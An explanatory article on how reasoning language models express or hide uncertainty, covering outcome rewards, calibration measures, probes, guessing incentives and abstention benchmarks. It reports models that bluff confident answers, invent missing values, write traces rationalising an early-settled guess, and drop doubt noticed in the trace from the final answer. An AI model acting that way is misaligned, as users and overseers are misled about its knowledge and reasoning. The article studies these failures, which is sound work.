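# Expressing uncertainty inside the reasoning of language models

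## Reasoning traces, confidence and not knowing

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps form the reasoning trace, which many researchers call the "chain of thought". The final answer comes after the trace and is usually the only part that anyone grades.

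In a reasoning trace, a model may try an approach and drop it, check a sum or recall a fact. When it lacks the fact, it may admit this plainly or argue confidently towards a guess. Researchers who study uncertainty inside reasoning want to know whether anything in the model's computation reflects the missing knowledge, whether the written steps show it, and whether writing the doubt down improves results. This matters in practice because users routinely take traces as evidence of deliberation and competence, as *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) points out.

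### Where long traces come from

Before anyone trained models specifically to write out steps, prompting them to do so was enough to improve their answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the work of that period with the ideas behind today's training, which are to generate several attempts at a question, evaluate them with an outside signal, and make the successful attempts more probable. Reinforcement learning does this systematically, with a reward as the outside signal. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define an outcome reward as one that depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning. It is often binary. In *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, the reward is 1 if the extracted answer matches the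 reference and 0 otherwise.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The prompt template required the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model wrote sixteen outputs for each question, and fixed rules scored the answers. A second reward, of equal weight, went to outputs that used the tags properly. The algorithm then took each output's reward, subtracted the average of the sixteen and divided by their standard deviation. If four of the sixteen answers are right, and we ignore the reward for tags, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right output scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the four right outputs more probable and the other twelve less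 probable. Each score applies to the whole output, so a sound step and a lucky guess in the same successful output get the same credit.

Nothing in this recipe rewards length, yet the DeepSeek team saw traces grow steadily during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with the model checking earlier steps and trying alternatives more often. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became common. The word itself earned no reward, so it presumably spread because outputs that rechecked a derivation were more likely to end in the right number.

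### A date that the model did not have

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, give an example of a trace whose arguments lead to a guess. The question asked for the year in which the painter Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra, a work made by throwing molten lead against the foot of a wall. The trace starts from the claim that the two men were contemporaries in the early 1960s, moves through Serra's birth year and early career to a commission in his early twenties, and ends at 1961 as "most plausible", with an estimated confidence of 75%. The correct answer is 1969. In 1961 Serra was finishing an English degree in California, about seven years before his first thrown-lead works.

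The trace does contain hedges, namely "seems likely", "most plausible" and the 75% figure, but it contains no statement that the model has no memory of the commission. The hedges suggest modest evidence for 1961, when the recollections in the trace fit 1966 or 1972 just as well.

Mei and colleagues then had a model reread the trace in a fresh session and told it to find flaws. The flaws it listed included a reliance on "inexact biographical guesses" and a failure to determine what a splash piece was, and the confidence fell to 20%. That figure is better, but a model told to find flaws tends to report them, so the second reading does not establish that the doubt was there the first time.

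An honest trace from the same recollections might have run like this:

> Johns and Serra were both working in the 1960s, but I don't recall this commission or its date. Serra's birth year makes anything before about 1960 unlikely. If the splash pieces belong to one phase of Serra's career, the dates of that phase would narrow the range, but I don't remember them. Any single year from 1960 to 1975 is a guess, with about a one in sixteen chance of being right.

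With this version, the model could still offer 1961 and label it a guess, give the range, or abstain by declining to give a definite answer. If it had a search engine, the sentence about the phase of Serra's career would be worth searching for.

### Kinds of not knowing

The Serra question is a case of a missing fact, since other people know the date but the model cannot produce it. More reasoning helps only if it turns up another fact from which the date follows, such as when Serra began to throw lead. Otherwise, a longer trace adds no evidence, and the sensible course is to look the date up or abstain.

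If the question leaves out Johns and asks only in what year Serra made "the" splash piece, it has no single answer, no matter how much the model knows about sculpture, because Serra made more than one, in 1968 and again in 1969. A school problem that asks for a travel time and gives a distance but no speed has the same fault. Both questions lack needed information, and a model that reasons honestly names what is missing in its trace. It can do this with complete confidence, because the doubt is about what the questioner meant or left out.

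A derivation that may contain a slip is different again, because everything needed to check it is on the page. In one of DeepSeek's printed traces, the model is asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, with a greater than 1. It squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, and then writes "Wait, wait" and goes back over the steps. This is worth doing because squaring can introduce false solutions. With a = 3, the fourth-degree equation has a root at x = 1, which satisfies the original, and another near x = 2.30, which does not. This kind of doubt concerns a particular step, and the model can often settle it by itself, in this case by substituting each root into the original equation.

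A bare "I'm not sure" would fit any of these situations but wouldn't help. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues for this reason that a single confidence number isn't enough, and that a model should trace the source of its uncertainty and choose its words to match. The paper contrasts "I do not recall X" with "It depends on what you meant by X". The specialist terms are epistemic uncertainty for a lack of knowledge and aleatoric uncertainty for ambiguity in the prompt, though usage varies.

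### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, so measuring it takes many answers. A model that answers "1961" at 75% confidence and is wrong may still be well calibrated. If 75 out of a hundred answers given at 75% are right, the model is perfectly calibrated at that level, and the 25 wrong answers are to be expected. If only 40 are right, the model is overconfident by 35 percentage points.

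Expected calibration error, the measure that Mei and colleagues use, averages such gaps over all confidence levels and weights each level by its number of answers. Add to the hundred answers above another 300 at 95% confidence, of which 285 are right. The gap there is zero, and the overall error is 100/400 × 0.35, or about 0.09. A run of easy questions has made a serious fault look small. (The Brier score works answer by answer instead, as the squared distance between confidence and outcome.)

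A model can also be well calibrated without its confidence being useful. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination, and the usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

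Suppose an error detector scores five answers, two wrong and three right. It gives the wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong answer has the higher score in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The model with its constant 60% produces only ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC also has a limitation. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score doesn't change it.

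### Internal confidence, hidden states and probes

When a model states 75% confidence, that figure is part of the text it generates. Internal confidence is an estimate that researchers get from repeated trials or from the model's computation, without relying on what the model states.

Measuring a model's internal confidence by repeated sampling requires the least access to the model. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) ask a model the same question twenty more times and take the share of new answers that do not contradict the original. If nine of twenty reruns of the Serra question gave 1961 and the other eleven named different years, internal confidence in 1961 would be 0.45. This is harder to do for a step in a reasoning trace, because a rerun may reason differently and never reach that step. Gani and colleagues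 therefore keep the trace fixed up to a given step, have the model write ten continuations from that point, and count how many are consistent with the step it originally wrote.

Token probabilities offer a second way to estimate a model's confidence. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a distribution concentrated on one token suggests more certainty than one spread over many. But the spread reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model may be confident of a year and still divide its probability between several ways of phrasing it.

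Those probabilities come from hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer of the model computes at each token, which later layers and later tokens use. People can't interpret these numbers just by looking at them, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from them. To build a probe that predicts errors, they run the model on a large set of questions, save the hidden state at a fixed point, such as the last token of the trace, and mark each final answer right or wrong. They then fit one weight for each number in the list so that the weighted sum tends to be higher when the answer is wrong. They test the probe on new questions, usually scoring it by AUROC.

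A high score shows that the hidden state carries information about the error, but not that the model uses that information. The probe may also have learned to detect something simpler than doubt, such as how rare the names in the question are.

### Decisiveness and faithful calibration

Decisiveness puts a number from 0 to 1 on a model's wording so that it can be compared with the model's internal confidence. In their 2024 paper, Yona and colleagues define it as the probability a reader would give to a claim based only on its wording, and they use another language model to score it. In the examples in Gani and colleagues' scoring prompt, "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" gets 0.689, a sentence that puts the odds at "about even" gets 0.506, and both "The answer is 100" and "not enough information" get 1. The score therefore reflects hedges but can miss a flat admission of ignorance,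 which matters for anyone who wants to use it to measure honesty.

Faithful calibration is the agreement between decisiveness D and internal confidence C. For one step of a trace, Gani and colleagues compute it as F = 1 − |D − C|. A step containing "probably", with D = 0.69 and an internal confidence of 0.70, scores 0.99. A flat assertion with D = 1 and an internal confidence of 0.4 scores 0.4. A heavily hedged step with D = 0.3 and an internal confidence of 0.9 also scores 0.4, because the formula penalizes too little and too much hedging equally. The score for a trace is the average over its steps.

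The formula for faithful calibration does not include the right answer, so a model that is sure the answer is 1961, and sounds sure, scores perfectly even if the answer is wrong.

A plain average of F also overrates models that are nearly always confident, because they can score well by sounding decisive everywhere. The 2024 paper corrects for this by giving equal weight to every level of internal confidence. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5. But a model that always sounded exactly half-sure would score 0.75, even though readers couldn't learn anything about its confidence from its tone. A middling score is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks.

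### Where the text and the computation part ways

With a measure for the words and another for the computation, several faults come apart that a reader of traces could easily run together.

A model may be uncertain without saying so in its reasoning trace. Suppose that repeated runs of the Serra question gave dates scattered over a dozen years, but each trace reached its date without a hedge. The spread of answers would show the uncertainty, but no single trace would. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a visibility problem, in which a model may encode that its line of reasoning is fragile and still produce a fluent, confident answer. Only a measure of the model's internal confidence can reveal that fragility.

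A model may also express doubt in its trace but leave it out of the final answer. For example, the trace may end with "any single year is a guess" while the answer reads "1961". Anyone who can read both the trace and the answer can detect this omission without access to hidden states, but a user who sees only the answer won't know that the year is a guess.

A reasoning trace can also express hesitation when the model has no internal doubt. It may be full of "wait" and "let me double-check" even though every continuation from that point arrives at the same step. Training with an outcome reward can produce this habit because it reinforces whole outputs, including any verbal tics. Counting hedges would then be a misleading way to find the model's weak spots.

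Finally, a model may argue confidently in its trace for an answer it had already settled on. This is called early commitment. Yu and colleagues test for something close to it by cutting a trace short after a given number of tokens, forcing an answer, and comparing the probability of the final answer at that point with its probability after the full trace. If "1961" already had a probability of 0.90 after ten tokens and finished at 0.92, the biographical reasoning in between had little effect on the answer. Such a trace fails the standard in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), which counts a trace as faithful only if its contents match what the model used to reach its answer. Early commitment is harmless when the model knows the fact, such as the capital of France. It misleads readers when the early answer is a guess and the model gives reasons for it afterwards. The Serra trace, in which "early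 twenties" fits 1961 so well, could be an example, but the model could also have worked forward from the birth year, and we can't tell which from the text alone.

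## Why training can favour confident guesses, and how written doubt could help

In the Serra trace, the model reasoned its way to 1961 when it should have admitted that the date was missing. One theory is that models guess like this because the tests developers use and the rewards they train with give no credit for such an admission. A second theory, about how the admission could have helped, is that later reasoning steps can use doubt only if it is in the text. Both theories rest on premises that need checking, and the second theory's premises are more questionable.

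### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a right answer scores one point and anything else, including "I don't know", scores zero. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p points on average. Even a one-in-sixteen guess at the Serra date averages 0.0625 points, so a model scores better by guessing than by abstaining, however unsure it is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) made this central to their explanation of why confident falsehoods persist. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users, and its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

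*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2% and got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini therefore scored higher on accuracy, the usual headline figure. When the prompt told both models to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score had come from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer.

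The same paper shows how judging methods by accuracy alone can lead developers to reject a fix. In one test, GPT-5 answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but with one point subtracted for each error, the score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

Kalai and colleagues focus mostly on how benchmark scores guide the choice of data, designs and training methods. An outcome reward applies the same arithmetic during training. DeepSeek's procedure samples sixteen outputs per question. If one guesses the correct year, 1969, and the other fifteen do not, the average reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so that output scores +3.87 and each of the others −0.26. An output that abstained would score −0.26, the same as a confident wrong year, but only a guess has a chance of the higher score. (If all sixteen miss, the rewards are equal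 and the question doesn't push the model in any direction.)

Favouring confident guesses matters because models have many gaps in their knowledge. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, leaves gaps even when the text contains no errors. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate how many never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof covers an idealized setting and a model whose probabilities match the text it learned from, so it doesn't show that errors are unavoidable. For example, a program that has a table of known answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else never errs. The proof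 explains why a model starts later training able to give plausible dates for birthdays it doesn't know.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

Exams have long discouraged guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. If an error costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining still earns 0, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points from answering. At 75% it expects exactly 0, the same as abstaining, and at 60% it expects to lose 0.6. The one-in-sixteen guess at the Serra date now costs 2.75 points on average. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two-thirds.)

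Other scales create the same incentive. A scale can give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so "I don't know" earns 75% credit when t = 0.75. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which makes the expected score for answering p − t. These scales all reward a decision to answer or abstain, whereas rewards based on the Brier score depend on the accuracy of a confidence figure.

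At a penalty of 3, o4-mini's original answers would score about −2.10 per question and GPT-5-mini's about −0.46. This reverses their ranking, though both models would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess in an exam and decline to answer where errors do more harm. Without a stated penalty, it has to apply the same level of caution to every use.

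### Whether models know p, and whether they act on it

The rule determines what a model should do with p but doesn't supply p, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* acknowledges. Yona and colleagues, who press this point hardest, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its errors down to 5% by abstaining, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers as well. At an AUROC of 0.85, near the top of what they found in the literature for factual questions, the loss is still about 28%. The incentive argument still holds, because a calibrated model gets its best expected score by answering only above t, but that score may not be very good, which limits what a penalty can achieve. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give the doubtful answer and hedge it, but a scale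 of right, wrong and abstain doesn't include that option.

The evidence is mostly against a second premise, that a model told about a penalty will respond to it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stated penalties from 0.1 to 100 points in the prompt and found that models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. They then applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On the hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.69 to just below 0, where 0 is the score for always abstaining. All ten models improved, but none scored above 0. This suggests that the stated confidence was too high but still held useful information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer.

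In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on twelve versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The models had reacted to the mention of abstaining, not to the threshold. Not knowing p doesn't fully explain this, since their choices barely followed the threshold even when the prompt included the chance that their answer was right.

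Larger models do somewhat better. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with stated thresholds, and all four abstained more as the threshold rose. At penalties of 3 and 9, they still scored worse than a model that always abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found a similar partial response in Google's Gemma 27B, where a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the stated threshold.

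However, these tests examine the open rubric more than the incentive argument. That argument concerns what a reward makes more probable over many rounds of training, and a model trained with right-or-wrong grading might well disregard one sentence about penalties. A fairer test is to change the reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) did this on logic puzzles, mathematics and medical questions, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for an error. Frontier models had largely ignored penalties stated in the prompt, but the models trained with these rewards became more or less cautious depending on the size of the penalty. Training a separate model for each penalty still worked better than training one model to adjust, so the adaptable model that Kalai and colleagues hope for remains harder to train than a cautious one.

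### Why the argument leaves the trace free

All of these rules score only the final answer. Kalai and colleagues limit their 2025 analysis to "the top-level decision of what is said". If the Serra trace states that the date is missing but the final answer is "1961", the output gets the same score as it would if the trace had bluffed. So an incentive to guess does not by itself create an incentive to bluff in the trace.

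Training can still change the trace indirectly, because traces that admit a gap tend to end in different answers. Suppose a guess has a 20% chance of being right, a bluffing trace always ends in a guess, and a trace that admits the gap ends in a guess half the time and in "I don't know" the other half. Under right-or-wrong grading, the bluffing trace scores 0.2 on average and the honest one 0.1, so training makes admissions rarer even though nobody graded them. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, a guess scores 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average and the honest trace −1.1, so training favours the honest trace. But a trace that argues confidently for 1961 and then ends in "I don't know" scores 0, more than either, because the penalty favours abstention regardless of the reasoning before it.

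The calculation changes if writing down doubt improves the answer. If admitting doubt led the model to recheck its work, and this raised the chance of a right answer from 20% to 30%, then even right-or-wrong grading would favour traces that admit doubt, provided they still ended in an answer. The growing use of the word "wait" during DeepSeek's training would fit this.

### Written doubt as information

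In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why written doubt should have this effect. They divide a trace into procedural steps and what they call epistemic verbalization. Procedural steps, such as a calculation, a substitution, or a rule applied to the line above, move the work forward. Epistemic verbalization, such as "Wait, is that correct?", expresses uncertainty about the work so far.

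A procedural trace can correct itself when there is a visible sign of error, such as two results that contradict each other, but many errors give no such sign. In the square-root problem from DeepSeek's trace, a model that kept the false solution near 2.30 could add it to the true one and reach a wrong answer without meeting a contradiction. Kim and colleagues call this silent divergence, and argue that only doubt without a visible trigger can catch it. In four reasoning models, such doubt accounted for 22% to 35% of the self-corrections they counted.

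They state the theory in terms of entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible answers. Sixteen equally likely years have an entropy of 4 bits, two have 1 bit, and certainty has 0. Let Y be the answer, s the text so far and v a written expression of doubt. The hidden states at that point may contain an assessment of whether the reasoning is on track. Kim and colleagues hold that this assessment is "informationally inert" while it stays unwritten, because the model generates each new token from the tokens before it. Once v is on the page, later steps can use it, and

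H(Y | s, v) ≤ H(Y | s)

In words, uncertainty about the answer given the text and the hedge is no greater than uncertainty given the text alone.

### True on average, not for every hedge

The inequality is a standard theorem. It holds for any v, including another line of algebra or an irrelevant remark (for which the two sides are equal), but only on average. Suppose that, judging by the text so far, one answer has a 90% chance of being right and a rival has 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. In a fifth of such cases the model writes "wait", and the two answers are then equally likely. In the rest it writes nothing, and the first answer is always right. The entropy is 1 bit after "wait" and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.2 bits, which is less than 0.47, as the theorem requires. But writing "wait" more than doubled the entropy each time, and the whole reduction came from the cases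 where the model wrote nothing.

There is nothing wrong with those hedges. Raising uncertainty is what doubt ought to do when the confidence before it was too high.

Kim and colleagues' main result is that even occasional hedging eventually drives the entropy towards zero. This requires more than an average reduction, so they assume that every hedge written while uncertainty is substantial lowers the entropy by at least some fixed amount δ. They do not prove this assumption, but they support it with experiments in which adding or removing doubt changed how often models got mathematics problems right. If it holds and the model hedges at a fraction ρ of its steps, the expected number of steps needed to bring the entropy from H₀ down to a target η is at most (H₀ − η)/(ρδ). For example, if the entropy starts at 4 bits, the target is 1 bit, and the model hedges at 5% of steps with each hedge removing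 at least 0.1 bit, the limit is 3/0.005, or 600 steps.

In the Serra question, sixteen years are equally likely and the model has nothing more to recall. On this assumption, it could narrow the sixteen candidates to the equivalent of two merely by doubting itself often enough, which no sound process could do without a new fact. The assumption is more plausible for a mistake in a derivation, which can be found without new facts, and Kim and colleagues drew their evidence mainly from mathematics. They also accept that when a model can search or use tools, an outside result can expose an error without any written doubt.

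A model can also have low entropy and be wrong. Once it has become certain of 1961, its entropy is zero, even if that answer is wrong. A useful hedge would then raise the entropy before any search or recalculation lowered it again.

Kim and colleagues' own measurements also show that spontaneous doubt is a rough sign of error. On average, only 24.4% of these unprompted corrections came in reasoning that had gone wrong. They reply that an unreliable warning is better than none. That is a fair answer if rechecking takes little compute and seldom leads a model to abandon a right answer, but the theorem doesn't establish either condition, so both need to be tested by experiment.

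### Unwritten doubt can still reach later steps

The claim that unwritten doubt has no effect has a more basic problem. When a language model produces a token, it draws on its earlier computations as well as the words in the text. It does this through attention, which lets each layer use what the layer below computed at every earlier token. An assessment formed at one step is therefore available to later steps even if the model didn't write it down. The theory itself needs some influence of this kind, because a hidden assessment must be able to affect what comes next to cause the model to write "wait".

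Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how confidence that isn't written in an answer can reach a model's stated rating, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a question and its own short, unhedged answer, then asked how confident it was. The hidden state at the line break just after the answer already carried confidence information, before the model had to give a rating. Attention then carried this information to later tokens. When the researchers replaced that hidden state in a high-confidence question with the one from a low-confidence question, the stated confidence dropped, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Unwritten confidence also affects decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that Gemma 27B abstained more as its separately measured confidence fell. At 38.6%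 confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, although the prompt set no threshold.

These experiments show that doubt can have an effect even when the model doesn't write it down. But they used short answers without a reasoning trace, so they don't show that a doubt at step 10 of a proof persists to step 200.

Kumaran and colleagues also mention that a model's hidden states are a function of the tokens before them. This weakens the information theory in another way. Once the text s is fixed, so is the hidden assessment, and it cannot contain information about the answer that s lacks. Writing the assessment down therefore adds no information, in the strict sense of Kim and colleagues' own measure, but it can save work. Similarly, writing down 340 and 68 adds no information about the product 17 × 24, which is fixed by its two factors, but most people find the sum easier with those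 numbers on paper.

There is a good case for writing doubt down. Attention passes information only upwards, from a lower layer at one token to a higher layer at a later one. A doubt that forms in a high layer can therefore reach only the few layers above it, whereas the written word "wait" enters at the bottom layer of the next step and passes through all of them. The word also makes a check more likely to follow, because "wait, is that correct?" usually comes before a check in the model's training text.

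### If the real reasoning is latent

Some researchers would go further and treat the whole trace, including its hedges, as a partial report of reasoning that happens elsewhere. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three accounts of why traces help. In the first, the model reasons through the written steps. In the second, any extra tokens would help because they give the model more computation. In the third, which Wang favours, the reasoning takes place mainly in the sequence of hidden states, and the trace sometimes reflects it and sometimes slightly influences it.

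Each account has evidence behind it. The text clearly matters when the answer has to pass through the written steps, as when a separate solver executes them. On some tasks, meaningless filler tokens keep much of the benefit of a real trace, which supports the extra-computation account. For the latent account, Wang cites studies in which researchers could tell from hidden states whether an answer was right before the trace showed it, and others in which adjusting a few internal features improved reasoning without written steps. Wang acknowledges that many of these studies did not control for the amount of computation, and offers the latent account as a default that better experiments could overturn.

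The three accounts of written doubt predict different results if an experimenter replaces each hedge with neutral filler of the same length. Accuracy should fall if the words themselves improve it, but stay the same if the benefit comes from extra computation. On the latent account, accuracy should also stay the same, unless the hedge had been redirecting the hidden states rather than only reflecting them. Kim and colleagues compared traces with an added doubt cue to traces with nothing added, so their result is compatible with the first two accounts and, if the cue redirected the hidden states, with the third.

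## Doubt that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer

Researchers can check from the text alone whether doubt in a trace reaches the final answer. They ask a question that has no definite answer, look in the trace for signs that the model detected this, and compare these with its answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) uses a problem that asks for (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 minus 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) but never defines ⊗. In one trace, the model writes "maybe the problem lacks sufficient information", then considers whether ⊗ is associative, and keeps returning to the wording of the problem until it runs out of tokens. In another, the model identifies the same gap and answers "I don't know".

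Most of the evidence from 2025 suggests that reasoning models are not good at this, even though spotting a missing definition takes reasoning. But much of that evidence comes from small open models, and the leading models of 2026 differ widely from one another.

### How AbstentionBench works

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has, by their count, more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It also includes answerable questions to catch models that abstain too often.

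Some of the questions have no agreed answer, rest on a false premise or ask for a personal opinion. Others leave out information the model would need, such as one that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give the dog's weight. In a dataset about current facts, a question counts as unanswerable if the correct answer has changed since the models' training data ended.

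For mathematics and science, the researchers made unanswerable questions themselves. From three existing tests (GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU), they took problems that give context before the question, and added a copy of each with the context deleted. For example, "A train covers 120 km in two hours. What is its average speed?" would become "What is its average speed?" Deleting the context guarantees that information is missing, though few users would leave out so much. Another dataset, UMWP, contains word problems that its makers altered to have no answer.

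An answer counts as an abstention if it admits ignorance, adds a caveat or points out what the question lacks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, classifies the answers, and its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains.

If the judge's 12% error rate is random, it would shrink a difference between models rather than create one. For example, if one model truly abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and another on 36%, a judge that errs 12% of the time in each direction would report about 58% and 39%. The greater risk is that the judge errs more on one kind of model. The labelled sample came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

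Abstention scores ranged from near-perfect on one set of well-known unknowns to near zero on a medical dataset. Model size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

### Less abstention after training to reason

Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the instruction-following models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, abstention dropped by 24%. It dropped even on the mathematics and science questions, where s1.1 had become more accurate on the problems that had answers.

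This fits the idea that right-or-wrong rewards favour guessing, but it doesn't test it directly, because both reasoning models learned by imitating traces from other models, not from an outcome reward. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. Abstention mostly improved through the earlier stages and worsened after the last one, which rewarded answers that a program could check. But on questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, when the model learned to imitate example responses. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those examples seldom included such questions. Guessing can therefore come from imitation as well as from rewards.

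Letting a model reason for longer didn't help either. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning trace at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and forced an answer. With more tokens, the model got more of the answerable questions right, but it abstained no more often on the altered GSM8K problems and less often on UMWP. DeepSeek R1 Distill followed the same pattern, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

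### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

The judge had so far read only the final answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues also gave it the reasoning traces, it found more expressions of uncertainty, even though the answers that followed were definite. But it also flagged uncertainty on more questions that did have answers, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize itself. Some of the extra doubt was therefore a habit of style, or was about a step in the working rather than the missing information.

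In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark the sentences in each reasoning trace that mentioned missing information. On unanswerable questions, the reasoning models identified the gap within about the first quarter of the trace, then kept reasoning. When they answered anyway, they often made up a plausible value. If a problem left out the number of students on a campus, for example, a model might assume a common figure and calculate with it.

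Their comparison also broadens the evidence behind the 24% drop. They tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from six families, each in an instruction-following and a reasoning version. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. They had told every model in the prompt that information might be missing and to abstain if so. This makes the failures more striking, but it may also explain why the possibility of missing information came up so early in the traces.

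In the same study, 83 participants recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models. They spent about as long on these questions as on answerable ones, while the models' traces tended to be longer when the question was unanswerable. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because they had seen examples and had a button for "not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to abstain in their own words.

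Liu and colleagues examined whether a model that fails to abstain could have done so earlier. The five open models they tested abstained on 17% to 54% of competition mathematics problems with a flaw added, although the prompt invited them to answer "I don't know". The researchers interrupted the failed traces at several points and demanded an immediate answer. The model could then abstain correctly in more than half of the traces that had run out of tokens and in a notable share of those that had ended in a made-up answer.

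These models also explained well what was wrong with the question, but in that test they were asked why it was unanswerable, which revealed that it was flawed. The interruptions are better evidence, though a trace with many stopping points has many chances to produce an "I don't know". Probes trained on the hidden states could also distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

### Fewer admissions of ignorance on factual questions

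A question about an obscure date has an answer, so declining to answer it signals a gap in the model's knowledge. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted how often models did not attempt questions from two factual tests, SimpleQA and FreshQA.

| Models | Instruction-following | Reasoning, trained on traces | Reasoning, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based, 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
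| Qwen-based, 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 480 | not tested | 81 |

The 32B instruction-following model declined to answer about half of the questions, while its reasoning counterparts answered almost all of them. On questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the smaller ones were right 2% to 4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 was right 11% of the time.

The prompt asked for a "best guess" with a confidence score, so a model could follow the instruction honestly by guessing and stating low confidence. The smaller reasoning models were overconfident instead. On the extra questions, their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 65 to 72 percentage points, and their accuracy was too low for them to have been underconfident by that much.

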